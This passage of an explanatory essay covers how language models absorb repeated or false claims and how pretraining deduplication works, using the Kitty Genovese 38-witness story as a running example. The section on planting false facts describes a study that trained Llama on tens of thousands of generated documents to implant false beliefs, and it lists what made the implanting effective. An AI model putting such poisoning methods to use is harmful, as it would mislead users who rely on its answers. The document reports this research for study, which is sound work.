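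Both models in this test still moved substantially towards the predictor's choice when its stated reliability was 25%, and even when it was 0%. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%. A likely explanation is that including an answer in the prompt makes it more probable, and that the stated reliability does little to counteract this. This would also help explain why printing a table a second time had such a large effect.

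Models can also repeat material from unreliable web pages when told to ignore it. In one task from *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two sources under instructions to ignore the unreliable one. The unreliable source was Reddit, and the other was Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times or Wikipedia. A grading model found traces of the Reddit text in 57% to 87% of the summaries by four models from OpenAI and Google. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

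### The illusory truth effect

People have a related weakness called the illusory truth effect. They tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had college students rate 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements came up in every session and others only once. The students rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true.

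*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes this experiment and gives the usual explanation, that a statement is easier to process the second time and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Studies that followed the experiment found the effect with fake news after a single earlier exposure, and with statements that contradicted what participants already knew.

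Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested 1,000 people and GPT-3, which predates current chatbots. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and had the people and 1,000 simulated participants rate them for truth, interest, sentiment or importance. In both groups, earlier exposure to a statement raised later ratings of its truth, but not of the other three qualities. The effect disappeared when participants had also rated truth in the earlier task.

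GPT-3 kept no memory between prompts, so Griffin and colleagues couldn't show it a statement in one prompt and test it in another. They considered training it further on the statements, but decided against it because this seemed closer to asking people about facts they had learned at school than to the standard experiment. However, the experiment they rejected is the one that matters for a training corpus.

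Bouleimen and colleagues reused the 100 statements with four newer models. Each model played a social media user who read five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. In the same prompt, the model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings between repeated and new statements, based on about 336,000 ratings.

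| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The researchers conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, a general tendency to rate familiar things more highly. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

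The difference between Gemma and Qwen matters to psychologists who want to use models as stand-ins for people, but less to someone worried about false claims, since Qwen's truth ratings rose by as much as Gemma's. The experiment compared five appearances of a statement with none, so it can't show whether the fourth or fifth had any further effect. The models were small, and Bouleimen and colleagues suggest repeating the work with larger ones. They also found that the surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself did.

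### When a model estimates how common a statement is

Neither kind of experiment shows whether a model's verdict on a claim depends on how often the claim appeared in its training data. Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) studied this indirectly in *On Fact and Frequency*. They took false statements about the climate that three models had correctly labelled false and reworded each in six ways that expressed uncertainty, for example as a possibility, a question or a common belief. About a quarter of the reworded statements were no longer labelled false.

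They also asked each model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of that type. All three models gave more lenient verdicts to statements with higher estimates. When the estimate was ten points higher, the odds that a statement was not labeled "false" were about twice as high in GPT-4o, 1.6 times as high in DeepSeek-v2, and 1.3 times as high in LLaMA3.

This is weak evidence that frequency affects the verdict. The estimates may poorly reflect real counts in the training data, and in two of the models they explained very little of the variation in verdicts. Wording could also have influenced both answers. Nearly half of the statements that began with phrases such as "it is believed" were not labeled false, which is reasonable because people may in fact believe a false thing. Van de Sande and colleagues call the work exploratory. Showing that frequency itself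 affects what a model accepts requires control over the training text.

### Planting false facts through training

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had that control, though the researchers added their text after pretraining. They chose 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

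The models did more than repeat the planted sentences. One trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than 350°F, used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models also stuck to most of the false facts when told to reason from first principles or when arguing with a second model, though they gave up the most absurd ones more easily.

To find out what made the documents effective, the researchers had another model revise a poor set that contradicted the planted story in places, referred to it vaguely and still had blanks for names. Removing the contradictions and stating the false fact more directly each made a large difference. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less.

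Four revisions of the finished set tested the effect of credibility. One replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation and mark of credibility. These three versions worked equally well. The fourth replaced technical language with plain language, which lowered the scores on some tests. It also made the documents more generic, so the drop may have had nothing to do with authority.

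This experiment is the most direct evidence that a claim's source matters little when the claim is in the training text, but it has gaps. No document disputed the planted fact, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would favor a credible source over a doubtful one. No version attributed the fact to a source with a record of being wrong. There may also have been little left for credibility to add at 40,000 documents, because most of the plausible facts had already taken hold by 10,000.

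The findings on consistency and directness may matter most for a canonical claim. Retellings of the Genovese story agree on 38 witnesses, while the corrections disagree with one another and often quote the claim first. If pretraining resembles this experiment, the corrections are at a disadvantage for these reasons as well as for being few.

### Learning which source to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a source can matter in training if the training data show how reliable it is. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of text. Definitions stated whom each alias referred to, for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about xyz, such as that xyz was a queen.

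Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as source names. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the questions and answers, and those from the unreliable source never did. Nothing in the text explained this, so the model could discover it only because definitions from the reliable source helped predict the answers.

In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, this time with no questions and answers. All of these definitions were correct, and only the strings distinguished the two sources. When asked about the new aliases, the model still did better on those that the reliable source had defined. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

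The difference was small but statistically significant. It grew as the strings became better indicators of accuracy, and it first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters. It was also larger when models trained on smaller batches. Commercial models are very large but are pretrained with large batches, so it's hard to predict how strong the effect would be in them.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from a new source than on those from the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. They also varied how often each source was right. When the reliable source was right most of the time, the model learned its occasional false definitions better than the true definitions from the unreliable source. The same effect would help a model learn the Genovese story, since the textbooks that repeat it are mostly accurate.

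### Web addresses as labels

Developers could make sources easier to tell apart by labeling each document, most obviously with its web address, which many corpora already record. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li tested such a label on text of mixed quality. They trained models on invented biographies, with seven tokens of junk for every useful one. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. At 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3, so junk did far more damage to the rarer facts.

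Putting the same special token before every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the model had no advance information about what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with the site's address, and conclude that a model can work out for itself which sites are rich in knowledge. But their data contained no conflicting accounts, so the token marked text worth storing rather than the more trustworthy of two accounts.

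Training on real web text has produced similar gains. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and leaves it out for the last 10%. The final stage is necessary because a model trained only with addresses does worse without them, and users don't usually put a web address before their questions.

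*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full URLs matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, averaged over nine tasks. Labels for a document's quality or for its topic and format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports the same token counts but attributes the gain to detailed labels in general. Because the two papers overlap heavily, they probably describe some of the same experiments and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

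The failure of the quality scores, which come closest to a rating of credibility, suggests that these gains don't come from models learning whom to believe. A full URL gives the model a lot of information about a page's subject, which helps it predict the words that follow. *Beyond URLs* offers a similar explanation, that detailed labels help the model encode topics.

### When a label could discount a retelling

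To discount the 300 retellings in the invented corpus, a model would need labels that show they share a source. A web address identifies the site that published a retelling, so the 300 retellings could carry 300 different addresses, none of which shows that the story goes back to Gansberg.

The model would also have to learn which labels go with the truth, and during pretraining it can check them only against other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues decided in advance which definitions were correct and made the questions and answers agree with them. In a real corpus, quizzes about Kitty Genovese mostly give the mistaken answer of 38 witnesses. Suppose a history site and a textbook site each make 50 statements that other pages also cover. The other pages agree with all 50 of the textbook site's statements but with only 49 of the history site's, because the history site corrects the number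 of witnesses. By this measure, the textbook site has the better record.

Source labels are more likely to help against false claims that appear mostly on unreliable sites. If a rumour about a miracle cure appears on 400 pages from sites that are often wrong about other things, while ten hospital sites deny it, a model could learn less from the rumour because of the sites' records on other subjects. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured only a small effect, and Slocum and colleagues found none from the names in their documents.

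More detailed labels, marking each retelling as descended from Gansberg's article, might do better. Software could assign them by tracing citations and shared errors, as copy detection does for databases. None of these training experiments used such labels, and they wouldn't be enough alone. The model would still be trained to predict "38" in each of the 300 retellings. It might learn to predict that number after the label for Gansberg's descendants and other numbers after the label for court records, but a user's question would come with neither label. The last part of the model's training would also have been on unlabelled text, in which the claim still outnumbers its correction.

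Labels could help a model retain a correction more than they weaken the claim it corrects. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk text did the most damage to the facts that appeared least often in training, and labeling the useful passages prevented most of that damage. If corrections of the Genovese story appear on sites whose content a model has learned to retain, the model may keep more of their detail, even if it still answers 38 when asked how many people watched.

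## How deduplication finds and removes repeated text

Before training, developers delete billions of repeated documents, a step known as deduplication. Labels, which developers seldom use, would leave every copy of a story in the corpus. Developers deduplicate to save computing time and to stop models from reciting their training text, and the software removes copies whether or not the text is true.

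### Why developers remove repeated text

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) argued for thorough deduplication in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They searched four datasets for repeated text, including C4, a collection of 360 million web pages. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word passage of wedding advice, beginning "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements", still appeared 61,036 times.

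"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the original C4 with two of the same size trained on deduplicated versions. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. A token counted as memorized if it belonged to a 50-token passage that appears word for word in the training data. After one pass through the data, 1.93% of tokens from the model trained on the original C4 were memorized, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. After a second pass the gap was somewhat smaller, at 1.57% against 0.26% and 0.17%. The tenfold drop the paper reports is a fair summary of these ratios, which range from six to fourteen.

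Recitation was much more common when Lee and colleagues prompted the original model with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document. The model then reproduced the rest almost exactly over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data also copied duplicated documents more often than unique ones, which suggests that some repeated text remained after deduplication.

Duplicates also make tests less reliable. Developers judge a model by how well it predicts text they held back from training, but 4.6% of the held-back C4 documents had a near-copy in the training set. A model can do well on those documents by reciting memorized text. Models trained on the smaller, deduplicated dataset predicted unique documents about as well as the original model did.

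The researchers did not study what else deduplication might remove. They point out that attribution text often appears in many documents, so cutting repeated passages could delete the attribution and leave the content. In a reprint of the Genovese story, this would remove a line crediting The New York Times, the plainest sign of where the reprint came from.

### Matching addresses and hashes

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler revisits many pages, so the same web address appears in multiple crawls. The simplest way to remove these copies is to keep one document per address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a version of this method. Its developers processed the archive in 100 parts and dropped any address they had already accepted from an earlier part. This method misses a text published at two addresses, such as the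 altered copy of Gansberg's article on two course websites.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. The same text always gives the same number, and different texts almost never share one, so software can find identical documents by comparing numbers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports that this step alone cut the model's web text from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

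Some developers save memory with a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which hashes the software has already processed. It sometimes flags a new text as a repeat, but it never misses a text it has already recorded.

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, because changing a single letter changes the number. This method would keep both the newspaper's version of Gansberg's article and the version with "their chatter". It would also keep two copies of a news agency report that Lee and colleagues found, which are identical except that one opens with a place name and the other with "(AP)".

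### Finding shared passages

A reprint can also be part of a longer page, below a menu or an introduction. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues joined a whole dataset into one long string and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "banana", the sorted texts are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The software stores only their starting positions, which are 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Texts that start with the same passage end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do here, so one pass through the list finds every repeat.

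In "Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better," Lee et al. removed passages of 50 tokens or more that occurred in more than one document, keeping one occurrence. They had checked 25-token matches by hand and found no accidental ones, then doubled the length to be cautious. This flagged 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in a collection of news articles. The method is fast but needs a lot of storage. For C4, a 350-gigabyte dataset, the suffix array used to find repeats took up 1.5 terabytes.

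*Olmo 3* uses a variant that marks any repeated string of at least 500 bytes (about 80 English words) and keeps at least one occurrence. It also deletes short pieces of text between two marked strings. This removed 14% of the text that remained after the earlier steps. Gansberg's opening sentence is shorter than either threshold, so deduplication would not remove it from a correction that quotes only that sentence of the article.

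### Comparing whole documents with MinHash

Many near-copies differ in small ways from beginning to end, so developers also need to measure how alike two whole documents are, usually with Jaccard similarity. Software lists every distinct run of, say, five consecutive words in each document, then divides the number of runs the documents share by the number found in either. Scores range from 0 for documents with no runs in common to 1 for identical documents.

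The score drops quickly as the wording changes. An article of 1,000 words has 996 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them with new ones, so the similarity is 991/1,001, or 0.99. Ten scattered changes lower it to 0.90, and fifty lower it to 0.60, although 95% of the words are still the same. Longer runs make the test stricter. With the 13-token runs that *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes, ten scattered changes in 1,000 tokens would lower the score to 0.77.

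Software can't compare every pair of documents in a large corpus. The 12.8 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after removing exact copies make about 82 quintillion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, gets round this with short summaries:

1. Apply a hash function to every run in a document and keep only the smallest result.
2. Do the same with many different hash functions. The list of smallest results is the document's signature.
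3. Cut each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers.
4. Treat two documents as possible duplicates if all the numbers in at least one band are the same.

The smallest hash is useful because the chance that two documents share it equals their Jaccard similarity. If the distinct runs from both documents are pooled, the hash function in effect shuffles the pool, so each run is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents have the same smallest hash only if that run appears in both, and the chance of this is the number of shared runs divided by the number of runs in the pool.

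The last two steps are a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items so that similar ones tend to land together. If two documents have similarity *s*, all *r* numbers in a band match with probability *s*^r. The band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^r, and all *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*^r)^b. The probability of catching the pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large web corpus from the company Hugging Face, uses 14 bands of 8 hashes on runs of five words. If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, each band matches with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.168. All 14 bands fail to match with probability 0.832¹⁴, or 0.076, so the method catches 92% of such pairs. It catches about 5% of pairs at a similarity of 0.5, and about one in seven million at 0.1. A retelling in the writer's own words will usually have a similarity near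 0.1.

Other developers choose different numbers. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, as did RefinedWeb. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of 4 on runs of three words. The table shows the formula's result for each choice.

| Similarity of the pair | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 | 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.2% |
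| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

*SomaliWeb v1* gives figures of 63.2% at 0.5 and 98.4% at 0.8 for its own settings, slightly lower than its formula implies. The difference has little practical effect, because its developers compute the exact similarity of each pair the bands catch and discard pairs below 0.8. The bands therefore only need to catch nearly all the pairs above that threshold.

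FineWeb has no such check, so it treats every pair that matches in at least one band as a duplicate, including about one in twenty pairs with a similarity of 0.5. Its developers accepted this to save computation. Each FineWeb signature has 112 numbers. Using 450 bands of 20 gives a sharper cutoff, but it requires 9,000 numbers per signature and takes far more computation and storage. Lee and colleagues also required a pair to pass a test of how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one text into the other.

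Finally, the software links the matches into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C don't match directly. Most clusters in C4 had only two documents, but one had 250,933.

The rule for choosing which document to keep from each cluster can affect a model's training data. FineWeb keeps a random document, whereas Olmo 3 keeps the most recently crawled one. If a crawler collected the online version of Gansberg's article both before and after The New York Times added its editor's note, keeping the latest copy would favour the version with the note, unless the crawler collected a course website's reprint even later. A random choice would favour the version with more copies, which is probably the one without the note.

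### Removing text by meaning

None of these methods detects two accounts of one event in different words. Embeddings can help. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software can treat each list as a direction in space and count two texts as duplicates if the angle between their directions is small enough. To avoid checking every pair, it can first group similar embeddings and compare only within each group. SemDeDup and D4, both from 2023, are methods of this kind.

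Choosing the angle limit is difficult. A strict limit removes little except near-copies, while a generous one could remove most of the 300 retellings in the invented corpus. But a correction is about the same murder, names the same people and often quotes the same sentence, so its embedding may be close to those of the retellings. If the software keeps only one document from the group, it could easily remove the correction. This is an inference from how embeddings work, and the result would depend on the network and the limit. Olmo 3 and FineWeb both compare wording instead of embeddings.

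### What exact repeats cost a model

Repeated text also makes models worse in general. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text with a small part repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it filled about a tenth of the training text, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one with 400 million. The repetition disproportionately damaged the model's ability to copy and its induction heads, internal components that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. The researchers suggest that this damage may be how a model shifts from learning general skills to memorizing.

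Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, object that the earlier experiment gave every model the same amount of text, which was too little for the large models and far too much for the small ones. They instead gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and also tried ratios from a quarter of that to four times that. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages that had already been deduplicated.

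In every run with repeated data, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents, which the researchers repeated in full a fixed number of times and mixed at random into the rest. This let them change the number of repeats without changing the total amount of repeated text. The model with 344 million parameters trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, of which about 690 million were repeated text. That could be 69 million tokens seen ten times, for example, or 690,000 tokens seen a thousand times.

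Results were worst between the extremes. The largest model did worst with about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and the smallest with about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000. At these worst points, loss on text the models had not seen was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. Loss falls very slowly as developers add computing power, so making up for even these small increases takes a lot more of it. With the standard amount of text, the largest model's worst run was only as good as a clean run that used 67% of the computing power, and the smallest model's was only as good as one that used 81%.

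Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a simple statistical model with no neural network. A few repeats have little effect. If a tiny pool repeats thousands of times, the learner can memorize it with little harm to everything else it learns. Between these extremes, the pool is influential but too large to memorize without doing harm.

The general pattern in this result is better supported than the 67% figure, which comes from a three-parameter curve fitted to six clean runs. The researchers describe that figure as a point estimate. The models are tiny by commercial standards, and the fitted trend can't hold for very large ones, since it would eventually put the most harmful number of repeats below one. The experiment also tested only exact replays of whole documents. Repeating an entire corpus seems to be much less harmful. The researchers cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues,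 who found that up to about four passes over the same data did almost no harm.

Copies of one famous article make up far too little of a corpus to do this kind of damage. Developers deduplicate because so many ordinary pages recur dozens or hundreds of times. Any change in the weight of a false story is a side effect.

### The whole corpus or each crawl

*SlimPajama-DC* (2023) argues that developers should search an entire corpus for copies and keep only one of each, because searching each source separately misses text repeated across sources. Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies this way.

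Deduplicating across crawls helped less than the FineWeb team expected. They had 96 crawls containing about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They ran MinHash on the most recent crawl first and worked backwards, deleting from each crawl any text that also appeared in a later one. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a random 350 billion of those tokens, did little better on a set of standard tests than a model trained on the text with all its duplicates, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

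To find out why, they compared the 31 billion tokens that had survived from a 2013 crawl with the text they had deleted from it, which came to 171 billion tokens after they removed the copies within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. In the samples the team read, the surviving text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

*The FineWeb Datasets* describes how removing duplicates across the whole corpus gives more weight to poor text. Suppose that a well-kept reference page appears in 50 crawls and a spam page in only one. A page drawn at random from the original archive is 50 times as likely to be the reference page as the spam page. After deduplication, the two are equally likely. Quality falls most in the old crawls, because they lose the good pages that reappear in later crawls and keep the pages that vanished after one crawl, which were often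 unmaintained.

Searching for duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb. The team adopted this method and also tried adding lighter forms of deduplication across the whole corpus, such as keeping one document per web address or deleting repeated lines, but every version made the models worse. They suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can make models worse.

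These tests could not reveal much of the damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured. A sample of 350 billion tokens is under 2% of 20 trillion, so even a page with a copy in all 96 crawls would appear in it fewer than twice on average. Training on all 20 trillion tokens could repeat that page 96 times. The FineWeb team acknowledge that small samples hide duplicates. This limits what the experiments show about how many copies to leave, but it doesn't affect the finding that deleted pages were better than surviving ones.

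Later comparisons showed smaller effects. A member of the team wrote on Hugging Face's discussion pages that removing copies across all crawls reduced FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of 1.3 trillion tokens, to about 200 billion. A model trained on 350 billion tokens did no better or worse with this deduplication than without it. But some of the deduplicated text had to be repeated to reach 350 billion tokens, so both training runs contained a good deal of repeated text.

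*DataComp-LM* (2024) reports a similar result for another web corpus, whose developers split it into 100 parts and deduplicated each one with a Bloom filter. A later search of the whole corpus still found many near-copies, but they did not seem to hurt the models. The developers suggest that either only very large numbers of duplicates do harm, or searching everything at once deletes many good documents. The FineWeb experiment on the 2013 crawl favours the second explanation, though both could be true.

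Many more reprints can survive when a corpus is split into parts that are deduplicated separately. Olmo 3's developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of their web text. If the invented corpus's 100 reprints all differed slightly from one another and fell into these parts at random, about 31 parts would contain at least one reprint, and each of those parts would keep one. If the reprints were identical, only one would survive, because the search for exact copies covered all the parts together. Under FineWeb's rule, one copy could survive from every crawl in which the article appeared.

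### Corpora from 2025 and 2026

FineWeb's settings have become a common choice. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the project to other languages, uses the same 14 bands of 8 hashes and five-word runs, but searches for duplicates across all the text in each language. Olmo 3's developers also used these settings for academic PDFs, though not for web pages. Settings vary more among other recent corpora.

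*Institutional Books* (2026) describes a collection of scanned books, which its developers compared paragraph by paragraph. They used SimHash, which gives each paragraph a 128-bit fingerprint and gives similar paragraphs similar fingerprints. Two paragraphs count as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most five bits. The developers split each fingerprint into six bands. Five differing bits can't fall in all six bands, so duplicates must match exactly in at least one. This let the developers search 1.4 billion paragraphs without comparing every pair.

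*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, goes back to searching each source separately.

| Corpus | Method | Where it looks for copies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, 2024 | MinHash | Within each crawl | 36 trillion tokens cut to 20 trillion |
| FineWeb2, 2025 | MinHash | All text in each language | Better models in most languages tested |
| Olmo 3 web pages, 2025 | Hashes, then MinHash, then suffix arrays | Whole corpus, then 32 parts, then 57 parts | 38.7 billion documents cut to 9.7 billion |
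| SomaliWeb v1, 2026 | MinHash with an exact check | Whole corpus | 1.08 million documents cut to 0.96 million |
| Institutional Books, 2026 | SimHash on paragraphs | Whole collection | 1.4 billion paragraphs searched |
| Fine PT-PT Web, 2026 | MinHash | Within each source collection | One document kept per cluster |

Combining deduplication methods seems to help. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* reports that, in its tests, models trained on text deduplicated with both MinHash and a Bloom filter performed better than models trained on text deduplicated with MinHash alone.

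Several developers delete copies and then repeat some of the remaining documents. *Olmo 3* treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but still deletes the copies and later repeats the documents that score well on a separate measure. *FineWeb2* and *Fine PT-PT Web* keep one document from each cluster and use the cluster's size to decide how many times to repeat it.

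## What deduplication leaves in place and what later steps put back

The usual deduplication methods compare wording, so they remove reprints but keep passages that make the same claim in different words. Developers then filter the remaining text, repeat some of it and have language models rewrite some of it. Each of these steps can raise or lower the weight of a canonical claim.

### The invented corpus without its reprints

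Suppose software finds all 100 reprints in the invented corpus and deletes 99 of them. That removes almost a quarter of the documents on the subject, but the claim's share falls only from 97.6% to 96.8%, because 301 documents still repeat it and ten dispute it. If a model matches these frequencies, about one sampled answer in 31 will give a smaller number of witnesses, up from one in 41.

Deduplication can even raise the claim's share, because newspapers reprint corrections too, as the Bend Bulletin did with the Times obituary of Moseley. If three of the ten corrections were reprints of the others, seven would remain, and 301 of the 308 remaining documents, or 97.7%, would repeat the claim. Deduplication lowers the claim's share only when reprints are more common among its repetitions than among its corrections.

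Deduplication works better on stories that people copy and paste, as they probably do with chain emails and press releases. If a story had 300 reprints and 100 retellings, deduplication would reduce the reprints to one and leave 101 documents against ten, a share of 91%. But teachers and textbook authors mostly put the Genovese story in their own words.

### Two retellings and a denial

Three made-up sentences show why retellings survive:

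- Retelling A: In 1964, thirty-eight people in Queens watched from their windows while a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death, and nobody called the police.
- Retelling B: Kitty Genovese died outside her New York home in 1964. Her neighbours heard her screams, and 38 of them watched, but nobody called the police until it was too late.
- Denial: It is a myth that thirty-eight people in Queens watched from their windows while a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death and nobody called the police.

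The table gives the Jaccard similarity of each pair, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Unit compared | A and B | A and the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of five words | 0 of 45 (0) | 17 of 24 (0.71) |
| Runs of three words | 2 of 47 (0.04) | 19 of 26 (0.73) |
| Single words | 10 of 40 (0.25) | 21 of 26 (0.81) |

The retellings make the same claim, but the longest run of words they share is the four-word "nobody called the police". No commonly used deduplication setting would treat them as duplicates.

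The denial repeats most of A word for word. With FineWeb's settings, the software would treat the two as duplicates about 60% of the time. In this example, it is far more likely to merge a claim with its denial than with another statement of the same claim.

Short examples make the risk that deduplication will treat a correction as a copy of the claim look larger than it is. A full correction also gives reasons, which add sequences of words that a retelling of the claim lacks, and many developers drop very short documents anyway. The problem is most likely on pages that quote a claim at length and add a line calling it false.

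### Removing retellings by meaning

Software that compares embeddings would probably put A, B and the denial in one group. If it grouped all 311 remaining documents and kept one at random, that document would have a 96.8% chance of repeating the claim. If the software separated the two sides perfectly and kept one document from each, the claim's share would be 50%. That is much closer to what the evidence supports, but the software would have to detect which texts disagree.

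A method that removed repeated claims would also have to distinguish copies from independent confirmations. In Greenberg's muscle-disease case, three independent laboratories reported similar results about the same protein, so a method that kept one report per finding could discard two of the three. Three retellings of a single report would probably also have similar embeddings, but deleting two of them would lose no evidence.

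The usual measures of a deduplication method's success don't show whether it deletes corrections or confirmations. For example, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) credits D4, one of the methods that compare embeddings, with improving training efficiency by 20%.

A more basic objection is that models need many exposures to learn a true fact. Software that kept only one document about each famous claim would also keep only one about the capital of France. A model trained on such a corpus might no longer repeat the story of the 38 witnesses, but it would probably also lack much accurate knowledge.

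### Copies as a sign of quality

The FineWeb team's experiment with a 2013 crawl suggested that pages with copies elsewhere are often better than pages without. Developers who keep one copy of each page can still use this information if they record how many copies they found. Rehydration puts some of the copies back. *FineWeb2* sets the number of copies in four steps:

1. Deduplicate all the text of one language and record the size of each cluster.
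2. Run the quality filters, which are rules about features such as repeated words and punctuation at the ends of lines.
3. Calculate what share of the documents the filters removed at each cluster size.
4. Give a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, so that its documents appear ten times, and a weight of 1 to every size with a rate above the overall average. Sizes in between get intermediate weights.

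Suppose the filters remove 50% of all documents, but only 30% of those with five copies and 40% of those with 50 copies. A surviving document with five copies then appears ten times. One with 50 copies appears five or six times, because 40% is halfway between 30% and 50%. All surviving documents with the same number of copies get the same weight, which depends on the share of that group the filters removed.

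In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the pages with no copies and the most heavily copied pages. The FineWeb2 team found a similar pattern in most of the other languages it checked. An earlier corpus, TxT360, repeated documents using hand-picked weights. Documents with two to five copies appeared three times, those with up to 100 five times, those with up to 1,000 eight times, and those with more than 1,000 ten times. The FineWeb2 team objected that this favours the most copied pages, which it found to be generally worse.

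They tested rehydration by training models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Their chart shows better test scores, and they call the improvement strong but give no figure for it in the text. Even languages that had gained little or nothing from deduplication benefited.

The best defence of using these counts is in *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two Salesforce models. They argue that too much deduplication can make a corpus worse, probably because how often a document naturally occurs is informative. Someone who reposts an article has usually decided that it is worth reading, and a page that stays online for years usually has an owner who maintains it. Counting every document once discards this information.

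Nijkamp and colleagues point out that most developers end up weighting a document somewhere between counting it once and counting every copy. Whether developers stop deduplicating early or repeat documents afterwards, a document's weight grows roughly with the logarithm of its number of copies. Nijkamp and colleagues report that frequent documents were better on average in their own tests, but they give no results and admit that the published evidence is limited.

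They object that developers usually make this decision during deduplication, where nobody can separate its effect from that of other choices. They instead record the counts and use them later as one signal among several. They also keep several near-copies from each cluster, so that a document they repeat can appear in slightly different versions. For Gansberg's article, a corpus built this way could contain both the newspaper's text and the version with "their chatter".

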